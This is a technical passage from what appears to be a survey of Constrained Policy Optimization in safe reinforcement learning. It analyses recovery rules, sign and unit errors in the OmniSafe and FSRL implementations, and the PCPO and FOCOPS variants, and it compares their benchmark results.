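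Let c_μ and b_μ be the gap and gradient for the mean, and c_B and b_B the value and gradient of B. Write s_μ and s_B for b_μᵀH⁻¹b_μ and b_BᵀH⁻¹b_B, and p for b_BᵀH⁻¹b_μ. The algorithm computes two numbers before it chooses a step. The first, m_μ, is the smallest mean gap that the trust region allows:

m_μ = c_μ − √(2δs_μ)

The second, m_B, is the smallest value of B among steps that also keep the predicted mean within its limit. Finding it is a one-limit problem of the kind CPO already solves, with −b_B as the reward gradient. If the step −√(2δ/s_B)H⁻¹b_B meets the mean limit, then m_B = c_B − √(2δs_B). Otherwise the best step slides along the mean limit's boundary, which gives

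m_B = c_B − pc_μ/s_μ − √((s_B − p²/s_μ)(2δ − c_μ²/s_μ))

The two numbers determine the tier:

| Test | Update |
|---|---|
| m_μ > 0 | Mean restoration: take CPO's recovery step for the mean, −√(2δ/s_μ)H⁻¹b_μ |
| m_μ ≤ 0 and m_B > 0 | Cantelli restoration: take the step that attains m_B |
| m_μ ≤ 0 and m_B ≤ 0 | Ordinary update: maximize reward under both constraints |

The mean comes first because B contains the square of d − μ. Once the mean μ is over its limit d, raising it further makes the square larger and B smaller, so an algorithm that minimized B alone could raise the cost.

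The middle tier can also raise the mean cost, but only up to its limit. Suppose b_μ = (1, 0), c_μ = −0.05 and b_B = (−1, −1) in the example. Lowering B is then equivalent to raising the original reward with g = (1, 1), so the best step is (0.05, 0.132) and B falls by 0.182. An ordinary update is therefore possible if c_B is 0.1, but if c_B is 0.3, Cantelli restoration leaves 0.118 for later updates to remove. Such a trade arises in a test environment called IcyLake, where a tile of deep snow always costs 2. An ice tile costs 0.5, with a 10 percent chance of a slip that adds 10, so its average cost is 1.5. Choosing snow raises the mean cost but removes most of the variance.

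Neither restoration tier takes reward into account, so the algorithm keeps CPO's priority of constraints over reward during recovery and extends it to a second constraint. Tangri and Calliess's worst-case bound on the size of a violation applies only to the ordinary update. Their main experiments compare the complete method with other algorithms, so they don't isolate the tiers' contribution.

### Switching back and forth near the limit

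A policy near its limit can alternate between gaining reward and repairing violations. Milosevic and colleagues observe that CPO tends to oscillate around the limit and overshoot it. They attribute this to noisy estimates of cost advantages and to the limit having no effect on the update until the policy is close to it.

The pattern is strongest in algorithms that ignore reward and lower only cost whenever c is positive. Suppose c is 0.01 and the gradients never change. The recovery step lowers c to −0.131, a full TRPO step then raises it to −0.031, and the next update raises it to exactly 0. From there, a little sampling error puts the policy over the limit and restarts the cycle. The predicted gain averages 0.076 per update, compared with about 0.14 for CPO, which would correct the small violation and then move along the boundary. CPO enters recovery only when an overshoot exceeds √(2δs),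 which is more likely if δ is small or the cost gradient is short.

Xuan and colleagues reduce the switching with a second, lower threshold, the "switch cost". The algorithm makes normal updates until the cost exceeds its limit, then makes recovery updates until the cost falls below the switch cost, before returning to normal updates. The idea comes from bang-bang control, in which a controller alternates between two fixed settings, as a thermostat turns heating fully on or off.

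If we set the lower threshold to a gap of −0.2 in the cost-only example, the gaps become 0.01, −0.131, −0.273, −0.173, −0.073 and 0. The policy reaches the limit once in five updates instead of once in three, and the average gap falls from −0.054 to −0.130. Sampling error can then cause a violation less often, but the average predicted gain also falls, from 0.076 to 0.062. With Xuan and colleagues' reward-preserving step, the recovery phase would not reduce the predicted reward, but each update would lower the cost by less.

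There is little experimental evidence on which recovery rule is best. Xuan and colleagues trained CPPO on the point robot's Circle task with and without recovery. The policy met the limit with recovery, but without it the cost rose to 15, well above the limit, and the reward was higher. The run without recovery removed both the reward-preserving step and the second threshold, so their separate effects are unknown. The comparison also does not support their suggestion that the switching rule improves reward.

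It appears that no one has published numbers comparing CPO's recovery direction with the alternatives while keeping the rest of the algorithm fixed. The 2017 paper does not report how often its runs needed the recovery step.

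## From 2019: what the software does and how it checks the step

Most people who use CPO run someone else's code. OpenAI included a version in its Safety Starter Agents, which accompany its 2019 benchmark paper on safe exploration, according to SourcePulse's *safety-starter-agents*. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) built OmniSafe because they saw no unified software framework for safe reinforcement learning. FSRL, another open-source library, also has its own version of CPO. OmniSafe and FSRL both use the one-limit formulas but depart from the 2017 paper in ways that change the step. The errors in sign and units described below are visible in the printed source code. Hand calculation shows their effect on a single update, but their effect on a whole training run is unknown.

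### From a batch to a case number

In OmniSafe, one policy update goes through these stages:

1. Differentiate the reward loss, which is minus the reward surrogate, and flip the sign. The result is g, the direction in which reward rises.
2. Solve Hy = g with conjugate gradient, then multiply y by H once more to get q = yᵀHy. The products with H use only every k-th state in the batch, where k is a setting.
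3. Average the cost advantages over the batch, weighted by probability ratios, and differentiate the average. The result is b.
4. Subtract the cost limit from the average total cost of a run. The result is c.
5. Solve Hz = b with conjugate gradient, and compute r = gᵀz and s = bᵀz.
6. Compute A = q − r²/s and B = 2δ − c²/s, and choose a case from the signs of c and B.
7. Compute the step for that case and pass it to the line search.

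FSRL follows the same outline but computes q, r and s as yᵀHy, yᵀHz and zᵀHz, the form Lim and Yoo recommend for inexact solves. It runs 10 CG iterations per solve. The student paper *Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO)* tested 10 to 100 iterations on two simple control tasks. With 50 or more, the residual was far smaller, but the reward curves looked much the same.

The case determines both the proposed step and what the line search will accept:

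| Case | Condition | Proposed step | Reward may fall? | Largest accepted rise in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | c < 0 and bᵀb ≤ 10⁻⁶ | TRPO step | No | −c |
| 3 | c < 0 and B < 0 | TRPO step | No | −c |
| 2 | c < 0 and B ≥ 0 | From the formulas | No | −c |
| 1 | c ≥ 0 and B ≥ 0 | From the formulas | Yes | 0 |
| 0 | c ≥ 0 and B < 0 | Recovery step | Yes | 0 |

Case 4, the shortcut for a cost gradient near zero, applies only when the cost is below its limit. If c is positive and b is tiny, c²/s is very large, so the program takes the recovery step.

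OmniSafe adds 10⁻⁸ to nearly every denominator, including c in the ratio r/c, but this does not handle every failure. When inexact CG solves make A negative, √(A/B) is not a number (NaN). Any comparison with NaN counts as false, so OmniSafe keeps the other candidate, λ_b, and continues without a warning. According to a comment in FSRL, q can sometimes be negative, which makes λ NaN. FSRL then skips the line search and leaves the policy unchanged.

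### The three tests of the line search

OmniSafe first tries the full step and multiplies it by 0.8 after each rejection, for up to 20 tries. The shortest step it tries is 1.4 percent of the original. At each length, it recomputes the surrogates and the KL divergence on the batch and applies three tests:

- The reward surrogate must not have fallen. This test applies only in cases 2, 3 and 4.
- The cost surrogate must not have risen by more than max(−c, 0).
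- The average KL divergence must be at most δ.

The reward test is an addition to the line search that Achiam and colleagues describe, which enforces only the cost limit and the trust region. OmniSafe drops the test when the policy is at or over its cost limit, because the correct step may then reduce the reward. In the two-parameter example, the correct step at c = 0.12 lowers the predicted reward by 0.045.

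Below the limit, −c is how much the cost can still rise, so OmniSafe's cost test matches the one in the 2017 paper. Above the limit, the paper's test requires the predicted cost to fall by at least c, which returns it to the limit, while OmniSafe accepts any step that does not raise the cost surrogate.

Suppose c = 0.05 and the proposed step is the correct one, (−0.05, 0.132), which closes the gap exactly. If its true KL divergence is slightly above δ, the search shortens it to (−0.04, 0.106), which leaves a gap of 0.01. The paper's test would reject this step and every shorter one, so the policy would stay unchanged and over its limit. OmniSafe accepts the shorter step and can remove the rest of the violation later. It can also accept a recovery step too short to reach the limit, which the paper's test would reject.

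However, the weaker test no longer guarantees that an accepted step reduces the violation. At c = 0.05 it also accepts (0, 0.141), which gains reward but leaves the violation unchanged. When the policy exceeds the limit, the search only keeps the violation from growing, so any reduction has to come from the proposed step.

OmniSafe's *Second Order Algorithms*, the reference page for a later release, gives the largest accepted rise in cost as max{0, c}, which could mislead anyone who reimplements the test. Under that formula, a policy that exceeds its limit by 5 could raise its cost by another 5, while a policy below its limit could not raise its cost at all. The printed source repeats the formula in the function's description, but the code below it uses max(−c, 0). The KL test has also varied, and the code in OmniSafe's tutorial accepts a divergence of up to 1.5δ.

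Other methods use similar searches. *SB-TRPO* (2025), a method for hard safety constraints, accepts a step if the KL divergence is at most δ and the cost surrogate is no higher than before. OmniSafe uses the same rule when a policy is over its limit. The two methods' rules always coincide when the limit is zero and costs can't be negative, because c is then never below zero. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) ran CPO with a target cost of zero, a shrink factor of 0.8 and up to 100 tries. The hundredth try is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the original step, so a search that gets that far leaves the policy practically unchanged.

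### When every try fails

If none of the 20 tries passes, OmniSafe restores the old parameters and returns a zero step. A numerical failure has the same result. When the KL divergence is infinite or NaN, the loop starts the next try without shortening the step, so it repeats the same step until the tries run out.

FSRL's search uses the same cost test and the same factor of 0.8, but it makes only 10 tries and first rescales the proposed step to Euclidean length 1, which discards the length that the multipliers determined. The tries then have lengths 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on down to 0.134. If h is the curvature of the KL divergence along the step, the correct length is √(2δ/h). With δ = 0.01, this lies between 0.134 and 1 only if h is between 0.02 and about 1.1. For smaller h, the search leaves part of the permitted divergence unused, and for larger h, no try passes the KL test.

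If all ten tries of the search fail, FSRL keeps the last rejected step instead of restoring the old parameters. In the two-parameter example, H is the identity and the search succeeds on its tenth try. If H were four times the identity, all ten tries would fail and the policy would still move by 0.134, with a predicted divergence of 0.036, above the limit of 0.01. A rejected step that raises the cost would also stay in place. Saving the old parameters and restoring them after a failed search would fix this.

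### The sign of r

OmniSafe's printed code computes the cost multiplier as

ν = max(0, λc − r)/s

This is Theorem 2's formula for minimization. But the g in the code is the direction in which reward rises, and the code's final step, H⁻¹(g − νb)/λ, is also the form for maximization. Both require λc + r. The students' walkthrough has the same mixture of formulas. The students also report that training on one task, LunarLander, always broke down at some point for reasons they could not find, but the printed formulas don't prove that their program had this error.

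In the two-parameter example with c = −0.05, the correct step is (0.05, 0.132). The code finds q = 2, r = 1, s = 1, A = 1 and B = 0.0175, which is case 2. The intervals for λ should meet at −r/c = 20, but the code makes them meet at r/c = −20. Projecting the correct candidate, 7.559, onto the invalid interval from 0 to −20 gives 0, where the dual value is so poor that the code chooses the other candidate, 10. It then computes λc − r = −0.5 − 1 = −1.5, so ν is 0 and the step is (0.1, 0.1). The predicted gap after this step is +0.05, which violates the linearized limit.

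The same thing happens whenever c is negative and r is positive, because λc − r is negative for every λ. The penalty therefore never applies to a policy that is below its limit and would gain reward by raising its cost, which is the main case the multiplier is meant to handle.

If b and c were in the same units, the line search would catch this error. It would reject steps that raise the cost by 0.1, 0.08, 0.064 and 0.051, and accept (0.041, 0.041). That step is within the limit, but its predicted gain is 0.082 instead of 0.182.

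The line search cannot fix the update when the policy is already above its limit. At c = 0.05 the code again finds ν = 0 and proposes (0.1, 0.1). Every shorter version of this step also raises the cost, so all 20 tries fail and the policy does not move. In the example, this happens for every gap from 0 to about 0.126. The policy would stay over its limit until a new batch changed the estimates enough.

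When r is negative, the error adds a penalty that should not be there. With g = (−1, 1) and c = −0.05, the correct step is the TRPO step, (−0.1, 0.1). The code instead computes (−0.215, 0.132), whose predicted divergence is three times the limit, and the search shortens it to (−0.110, 0.068). The shortened step achieves 11 percent less gain than the correct one, but the error does no other harm.

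FSRL's expression, λc − r, is correct because FSRL defines its cost gradient as the gradient of *minus* the cost, which reverses the sign of r. OmniSafe's code for PCPO, a related algorithm, uses the same reward gradient as its CPO code and correctly adds r, so the minus sign in the CPO code looks like a mistake rather than a different convention.

The printed source code comes from a development version. A later release splits the update into smaller functions, and its reference page describes them but doesn't give the formula for ν. Ecosyste.ms' *PKU-Alignment/omnisafe issues and pull requests* lists titles numbered from 252 to 365, and none mentions the sign of the multiplier or the scale of the cost gap. A fix could still be under another title, so users should check the line that computes ν in their installed copy.

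### The units of c and b

The gap c compares the average total cost of a run with the limit, while the gradient b comes from an average over time steps. In a run of T steps, a change that adds 0.01 to the average advantage adds about 0.01 × T to the total cost, so b has to be multiplied by T to match c. The surrogate problem in the 2017 paper uses discounted costs, so its factor is 1/(1 − γ) instead, which is 200 when γ = 0.995. OmniSafe's code doesn't multiply b by either factor.

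If the gradient b is too short by a factor of T, s is too small by a factor of T² and c²/s is too large by a factor of T². The test that chooses the case therefore treats the cost boundary as T times farther away than it is. For runs of 1,000 steps, c²/s is a million times too large.

Because the constraint boundary appears to lie outside the trust region, B is almost always negative. The program then takes a full TRPO step when the average cost is below the limit (case 3) and a pure recovery step when it is above (case 0). It seldom uses the formulas for λ and ν.

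To see this in the example, suppose runs last 50 steps, about as long as the point robot's on the Circle task. If the correct gradient is b = (1, 0), the code works with (0.02, 0) and s = 0.0004. Cases 1 and 2 should cover every gap within 0.141 of zero, but they now require a gap within 0.0028. The final steps, after a line search with the linear and quadratic models, are:

| Version of the code | c = −0.05 | c = 0.05 |
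|---|---|---|
| Correct signs and units | (0.05, 0.132) | (−0.05, 0.132) |
| Wrong sign only | (0.041, 0.041) | No change |
| Wrong units only | (0.1, 0.1) | (−0.141, 0) |
| Wrong sign and wrong units | (0.1, 0.1) | (−0.141, 0) |

The last two rows are identical because the TRPO step and the recovery step do not depend on ν. The unit error thus hides the sign error. If only the units were corrected, the sign error would take effect, and a policy slightly over its limit could then get stuck, so a repair should fix both.

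The unit error also disables the cost test below the limit. In the example at c = −0.05, the step (0.1, 0.1) raises the per-step surrogate by 0.002, which the test compares with an allowance of 0.05. The step passes even though it raises the cost of a run by 0.1 and puts the policy over its limit. Above the limit the allowance is zero, so the test depends only on the sign of the change and works in any units.

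How rare cases 1 and 2 become follows from a general bound. The cost gradient in the code is b = E[A_C ∇log π], so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

|bᵀx| ≤ √(E[A_C²]) × √(xᵀHx)

Within the trust region, the second factor is at most √(2δ), so the predicted per-step cost can change by at most √(2δ) times the root-mean-square cost advantage. With δ = 0.01 and a root-mean-square advantage of 1, cases 1 and 2 can occur only if the average cost of a run is within 0.141 of the limit. If each unsafe time step costs 1 and a batch has 20 runs, the average cost is a multiple of 0.05. Only five such values fall in that range when the limit is a whole number.

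FSRL has a similar problem. By default, it subtracts the mean from the cost advantages and divides them by their standard deviation, but it leaves c in cost per run. The root-mean-square advantage is then always 1, so apart from sampling error, the range of 0.141 applies to every task. With a limit of 10, the average cost would have to lie between 9.86 and 10.14. Standardizing also weakens the shortcut for a small b, because when a batch contains almost no cost, the remaining advantages are mostly prediction error, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation turns that error into a gradient of ordinary size.

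OmniSafe would correct the units if it divided c by the average run length before choosing the case, and again in the line search. FSRL would also have to divide c by the standard deviation it used to scale the advantages. Neither library's printed CPO code makes these corrections, and OmniSafe's PCPO code uses the same unscaled c.

*BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) compares a method for limiting rare high costs with several OmniSafe algorithms, including CPO. Its tasks set the limit as a cost per time step, so it converts both the cost statistic and the cost advantages from episode units to per-step units. If it divides both by the same number, c²/s stays the same and the mismatch remains, because only a change in the ratio of c to b can remove it.

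OmniSafe records the case at every update, so its logs can be used to check the unit analysis. If the analysis is right, a typical run should consist almost entirely of cases 0 and 3. Published "CPO" results from these libraries would then come from an algorithm that switches between increasing reward and reducing cost, not from the 2017 algorithm. How often trained networks exceed their limits in benchmarks has to be measured separately.

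### Estimating b

Correct formulas still need accurate estimates. The cost gradient that Achiam and colleagues overestimated for the ant and the humanoid was too long, the opposite of the unit error. Its length depended on a setting of generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which relies on a critic, a network trained to predict the future cost V(s) from each state s. After each time step, the program computes the prediction error

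e_t = C_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

where C_t is the cost at time t. The advantage estimate is the weighted sum

e_t + (γw)e_{t+1} + (γw)²e_{t+2} + …

The weight w, between 0 and 1, is usually called λ in the literature, but it is unrelated to the multiplier. With w = 1, the estimate relies on all the later costs in the run, which makes it noisy. With a smaller w, the estimate relies more on the critic, which reduces noise but adds bias if the critic is wrong.

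Achiam and colleagues used w = 0.95 for the reward on every task. For the cost, any value worked for the point robot, and they kept 1. The ant and the humanoid needed a value below 1 to avoid the overestimate. They tried 0.5, 0.92 and 1, chose 0.5, and found 0.92 nearly as good. With their discount factor of 0.995, the weights extend over roughly the next 200 time steps for w = 1, 12 for w = 0.92 and 2 for w = 0.5. Noise from distant costs therefore caused the overestimate, and the exact cutoff mattered little.

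The paper doesn't explain why noise should lengthen the gradient, but a short calculation suggests a reason. Write the estimate as b plus a random error. The error averages to zero, but its contribution to s does not, because s is quadratic in b. For n parameters, N independent time steps and advantages with variance σ², the estimate of s is too large by about

σ²n/N

on average, if H is exact. The humanoid's policy has about 9,000 parameters and its batch 50,000 time steps, so the excess is about 0.18σ². With w = 1, σ² itself grows with the number of later steps that contribute noise. The point robot's runs last only 15 to 65 steps, depending on the task, compared with 500 for the ant and 1,000 for the humanoid, which fits the finding that only the larger robots needed a smaller w. Time steps within a run are not really independent, and both damping and early stopping of CG reduce the excess,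 so the formula gives only a rough size.

### Estimating c

The gap c is a plain average over runs, so its error depends on the number of runs, not the number of time steps. With roughly 50 runs in a Humanoid-Circle batch and a standard deviation of 10 in the cost per run, the standard error of c is about 1.4, or 14 percent of the limit of 10. CPO leaves no margin when the limit is active, so an error of this size often means the true cost exceeds the limit.

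A margin can absorb part of the error. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) tightens CPO's cost constraint by a term β that accounts for the finite sample. A second term, ε, corrects for differences in the distribution of starting states. The experiments used between 2,000 and 32,000 parallel environments and two ways of estimating cost. β accounted for most of the improvement in meeting the limit, while ε alone had little effect. With one cost estimate, adding β was enough to meet the limit at every scale. With the other, the policy still broke the limit in several settings even with both terms, because β covers sampling error but not the critic's prediction errors. Lowering w has the same weakness, since it reduces noise in b by relying more on the critic.

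## From 2020: projection and first-order substitutes for the dual solution

Two algorithms from 2020 keep CPO's surrogates but avoid solving its dual problem. Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO) takes the TRPO step and then corrects it to meet the cost limit. First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS) computes an ideal new policy and trains the network to imitate it. Both outperformed CPO in their designers' experiments, but they often rank below it in a 2026 benchmark.

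### Objections to CPO's step

In *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, Zhang, Vuong and Ross list three sources of error in CPO's step: sampling, the linear and quadratic approximations, and the inexact CG solves. They argue that these errors cause extra recovery steps and backtracking, which waste samples. For the point robot, an ineffective update wastes 50,000 time steps. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, object that recovery steps ignore reward and can slow learning. *CAPSULE* (2026) also objects to the amount of computation the Fisher matrix requires.

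Yang and colleagues found direct evidence that CG errors matter when they ran PCPO on Grid, a traffic-light task. With 10 CG iterations, PCPO exceeded the cost limit more than TRPO, which ignores costs. The largest eigenvalue of H was many times the smallest, so 10 iterations gave a poor estimate of H⁻¹b. Increasing the number of iterations to 20 reduced both the error and the violations. CPO also uses H⁻¹b, so it is vulnerable to the same error.

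When Yang and colleagues removed CPO's backtracking line search at δ = 0.01, policies met their constraint limits slightly sooner, but the reward varied much more between runs, especially on Point-Circle.

### PCPO: take the TRPO step, then project it

PCPO starts from the TRPO step, x_T = √(2δ/q) H⁻¹g, and looks for the closest step that meets the linearized cost limit:

minimize ½(x − x_T)ᵀL(x − x_T) subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0

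The matrix L defines distance. L = H approximates the KL divergence, and L = I gives ordinary Euclidean distance between parameters. If x_T meets the limit, it is the answer. Otherwise, introduce a multiplier μ for the limit and set the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero. This gives L(x − x_T) + μb = 0, so x = x_T − μL⁻¹b. The step must end on the boundary, where c + bᵀx = 0, so

μ = (c + bᵀx_T)/(bᵀL⁻¹b)

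Since bᵀx_T = r√(2δ/q), the two versions of the update are

KL: x = √(2δ/q) H⁻¹g − max(0, (c + r√(2δ/q))/s) H⁻¹b

Euclidean: x = √(2δ/q) H⁻¹g − max(0, (c + r√(2δ/q))/(bᵀb)) b

The KL version needs two CG solves, the same number as CPO with one limit. The Euclidean version needs only one, because it never computes H⁻¹b.

In the two-parameter example, H is the identity, so the versions agree. For c = −0.05, the TRPO step (0.1, 0.1) overshoots the limit by 0.05, and projection moves it to (0.05, 0.1). The predicted gain is 0.15, compared with 0.182 for the dual solution. PCPO loses reward because it stops as soon as it reaches the boundary and uses only 62.5 percent of the permitted divergence. CPO uses the rest to move along the boundary to (0.05, 0.132).

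The KL version is closely related to the dual solution. When the projection is active, we can write its step as x₀ + √(2δ/q) d, where x₀ is the nearest boundary point and d is the slide direction from the one-limit solution. CPO also starts at x₀ and moves along d, but it scales d by 1/λ_a, while PCPO scales it by 1/λ_b = √(2δ/q). PCPO therefore uses TRPO's λ and the optimal ν for that λ. In the example, λ is 10 and ν is (10 × −0.05 + 1)/1 = 0.5, which again gives (0.05, 0.1).

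Moving less along the constraint boundary helps when the objective and constraint gradients are nearly parallel and sampling noise could reverse the direction of that movement. With g = (1, 0.01), PCPO's step is (0.05, 0.001), which gives up less than 3 percent of CPO's predicted gain.

### Why PCPO needs no recovery rule

If b is nonzero, some step meets the linearized limit when we ignore the trust region, so the projection has a solution. For c = 0.2, where CPO must use its recovery step, PCPO takes the step (−0.2, 0.1), which meets the linearized limit in one update. But the step's predicted divergence is 0.025, two and a half times δ.

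When the KL projection is active, its predicted divergence is

c²/(2s) + δ(1 − r²/(qs))

It exceeds δ once c is greater than |r|√(2δ/q), which is 0.1 in the example. At c = 1 it is about 50 times δ, far outside the range where the approximations are reliable.

If the current policy meets its limit, the KL projection stays inside the trust region, but the Euclidean projection may leave it. For example, if H is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, g = (0, 1), b = (1, 1), c = 0 and δ = 0.01, the Euclidean step is (−0.071, 0.071) and its predicted divergence is 25 times δ. The divergence is this large because the correction moves equally along both axes, although the divergence is far more sensitive to movement along the first.

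On the boundary, the KL version stops only where g is a nonnegative multiple of b, which is the usual condition for a constrained optimum. The Euclidean version stops where H⁻¹g is a multiple of b, so it can stop at the wrong point or drift away from a true optimum. This may explain why the reward fluctuated more with Euclidean projection in several of Yang and colleagues' tasks. On the harder tasks, though, Euclidean projection met the limits better, probably because it does not depend on an estimate of H⁻¹b.

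Yang and colleagues' algorithm has no line search, but *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, OmniSafe's guide to its version, shows a CPO-style search with up to 200 tries. With a shrink factor of 0.8, that search would shorten the step for c = 0.2 to (−0.102, 0.051), leaving a gap of 0.098, which is larger than the 0.059 that CPO's recovery step leaves.

### PCPO's results in 2020

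Yang and colleagues compared PCPO with CPO on six tasks, with five runs of each. The tasks were Circle and Gather, each with a point robot and with an ant, plus Grid and a traffic-merging task called Bottleneck. The experiments used rllab, the same framework as the 2017 experiments, but without cost shaping.

"Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization" reports about 3.5 times less constraint violation and 15 percent more reward for PCPO across the tasks. At equal reward, CPO accumulated 66 times as much violation as PCPO on Point-Circle and 15 times as much on Point-Gather. PCPO also performed better when the batches were reduced to 1 percent of their original size.

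The choice of δ probably favored PCPO. Yang and colleagues used 0.0001 for every algorithm, a hundredth of the 2017 value. This shortens CPO's recovery steps to a tenth of their former length but doesn't limit PCPO's projection. In the two-parameter example with c = 0.2, PCPO would close the gap in one update, with a predicted divergence of 200 times δ, while CPO would need 14 updates. The experiments therefore can't separate the benefit of projection from the benefit of much larger corrective steps.

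### FOCOPS: solve for a policy instead of a step

FOCOPS goes back to the surrogate problem and solves it over all possible policies, without restricting them to those the network can represent. If the current policy meets its limit, the best new policy has the form

π*(a|s) = π_k(a|s) exp[(A(s, a) − νA_C(s, a))/λ] / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The penalized advantage A − νA_C plays the role of CPO's penalized gradient g − νb. Suppose a state has two equally likely actions, and the first has a reward advantage and a cost advantage of 1, while both are −1 for the second. With λ = 1.5, the new probability of the first action is 79 percent for ν = 0, 66 percent for ν = 0.5 and 21 percent for ν = 2.

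The dual problem also keeps its structure. FOCOPS's multipliers minimize

λδ − (1 − γ)cν + λE[log Z(s)]

Apart from the factor 1 − γ, the first two terms are the same as in CPO's dual. For small policy changes, the third term is approximately V/(2λ), where V is the variance of the penalized advantage under the current policy. This term corresponds to Q/(2λ) in CPO's dual, except that Q includes only the effect of policy changes that the network's parameters can produce.

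Computing Z requires a sum or integral over all actions in every state, so FOCOPS does not solve this dual problem. It fixes λ at a value found by trial and error, 1.5 or 1.0 in the paper, and learns ν with PDO's rule, capping its value. An exact gradient step on the dual would use the predicted gap after the update, but FOCOPS drops the predicted change in cost and uses only the current gap c. The main text misprints the dropped term as a reward advantage, while the appendix derives it with the cost advantage. Without this term, ν falls whenever the policy's cost is below the limit, even if the next step would cross it. By contrast, CPO's multiplier in the example is already 0.622 at c = −0.05, while the cost is still below the limit.

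FOCOPS then trains the network by gradient descent on the average KL divergence between its policy and π*. It skips states where the policy has already moved by more than δ, and ends the update when the average change exceeds δ. This stopping rule matters because a fixed λ does not enforce the trust region. The paper standardizes the advantages, so V is about 1 when there is no cost penalty. The speed-limit experiments use δ = 0.02, for which λ should be about 5. With λ = 1.5, the target policy's KL divergence from the current policy is roughly ten times δ.

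FOCOPS avoids Taylor approximations and CG solves, but it still has sampling error. It also adds two sources of error, since the network may not match π* and ν may be out of date.

### FOCOPS's results in 2020

Zhang and colleagues compared FOCOPS with their own PyTorch version of CPO, which they based on Achiam's published code. Six tasks limited a robot's speed to about half of what an unconstrained policy reached, and two were versions of Circle. The table gives average results over ten seeds:

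| Task | Cost limit | CPO return | CPO cost | FOCOPS return | FOCOPS cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103.12 | 1,406 | 100.25 | 1,830 | 102.75 |
| HalfCheetah | 151.99 | 1,471 | 150.05 | 1,612 | 152.36 |
| Hopper | 82.75 | 1,167 | 80.39 | 1,953 | 81.84 |
| Humanoid | 20.14 | 3,953 | 15.83 | 4,530 | 18.63 |
| Swimmer | 24.52 | 20.3 | 23.88 | 31.9 | 25.29 |
| Walker2d | 81.89 | 1,040 | 78.12 | 2,486 | 81.27 |
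| Ant-Circle | 50 | 391 | 50.0 | 966 | 49.9 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 50 | 671 | 47.9 | 1,106 | 49.9 |

FOCOPS earned more reward on every task, but its average cost slightly exceeded the limit on HalfCheetah and Swimmer. Some of the settings favored FOCOPS. Its δ was 0.02 on the speed tasks and 0.04 on Circle, compared with 0.01 for CPO. The speed-task batches also held only 2,048 time steps, about two full-length runs, so CPO had to solve for its multipliers from a very noisy c. Small batches cannot explain the large differences on Circle, where each batch held 50,000 time steps.

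### Recent benchmarks

In 2026, Belouadah and colleagues tested their own method, CSPO, along with CPO and several substitutes. CSPO learns a multiplier ν and adds αc/(bᵀb) to it while the policy is over its limit, where α is between 0 and 1. The added term is the multiplier a Euclidean projection would use to close a fraction α of the current gap.

The benchmark covers nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25, five seeds and 10 million time steps per run. The table shows seven of them. Each entry is an interquartile mean, the average after discarding the highest and lowest quarters of the results:

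| Task | CPO return | CPO cost | CSPO return | CSPO cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,056 | 19.6 | 3,232 | 24.5 |
| Humanoid | 6,213 | 18.3 | 6,497 | 18.0 |
| Hopper | 1,639 | 28.1 | 1,692 | 7.1 |
| CarButton | 0.85 | 33.3 | 0.70 | 23.4 |
| CarGoal | 26.67 | 27.4 | 27.11 | 24.0 |
| PointButton | 7.02 | 25.0 | 10.15 | 24.4 |
| PointGoal | 22.58 | 26.9 | 23.79 | 23.7 |

CPO's returns are often close to CSPO's, but CPO exceeds the cost limit on four of these seven tasks, while CSPO meets it on all of them. CSPO used an α of 0.85 for the walking and swimming robots and 0.3 for navigation, so it had some tuning for each type of task.

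The older substitutes often do worse than CPO here, the reverse of the 2020 results. PCPO has a return of 1,729 on Ant and 4,706 on Humanoid. FOCOPS has a return of 5,296 on Humanoid with a cost of 26.7, and 15.56 on PointGoal with a cost of 30.8. On HalfCheetah, however, FOCOPS stays within the cost limit with a return of 2,871, compared with 2,008 for CSPO.

All the baselines ran in OmniSafe, so the implementation faults described earlier may affect the CPO and PCPO results. The rankings also change between benchmarks. In *CRAX* (2026), FOCOPS is one of the two strongest baselines, with a cost below 25 in 83 percent of the environments. It does best on navigation and worst on forward locomotion, almost the opposite of its pattern in Belouadah and colleagues' results.

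Other comparisons use different code or limits. *SB-TRPO* takes its implementations of CPO, PCPO and FOCOPS from another library, SafePO, and sets the cost limit to zero, which is a much harder test because any cost is a violation. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), CPO generally meets a limit of 25, but its cost varies more around the limit than the cost of the paper's own method.

### Computing time

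The computation required for CPO's step appears to matter little at these network sizes. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark of operations research problems, measured training times on a machine with four virtual processors and one graphics card. CPO took almost exactly as long as TRPO with a learned multiplier, which needs only one CG solve per update, and FOCOPS took about as long as CPO. The timing comparison doesn't identify the CPO implementation.

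A rough count makes this plausible. With Zhang and colleagues' settings, CPO's two solves need about 20 products with H, each taking about as much computation as a gradient. FOCOPS makes up to 10 passes over the batch, equivalent to about 10 full gradients. Both methods also run the simulator and train the networks that predict future reward and cost.

Collecting data faster can save more time than reducing the computation in each update. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* trained CPO and two other algorithms on a navigation task. Running about 8,000 environments in parallel took much less time than the standard setup, with similar rewards and better constraint satisfaction.

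## Several cost limits at once

Many tasks have more than one limit. *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that must stay in its lane, avoid other vehicles and keep above a minimum speed.

Applying the one-limit formulas to each limit separately fails when the cost gradients overlap. For example, let H be the identity matrix, g = (1, 1, 1) and δ = 0.01. Limit 1 has b₁ = (1, 0, 0) and c₁ = −0.02, and limit 2 has b₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and c₂ = −0.05. The first cost can therefore rise by 0.02 and the second by 0.05, amounts we call the slacks.

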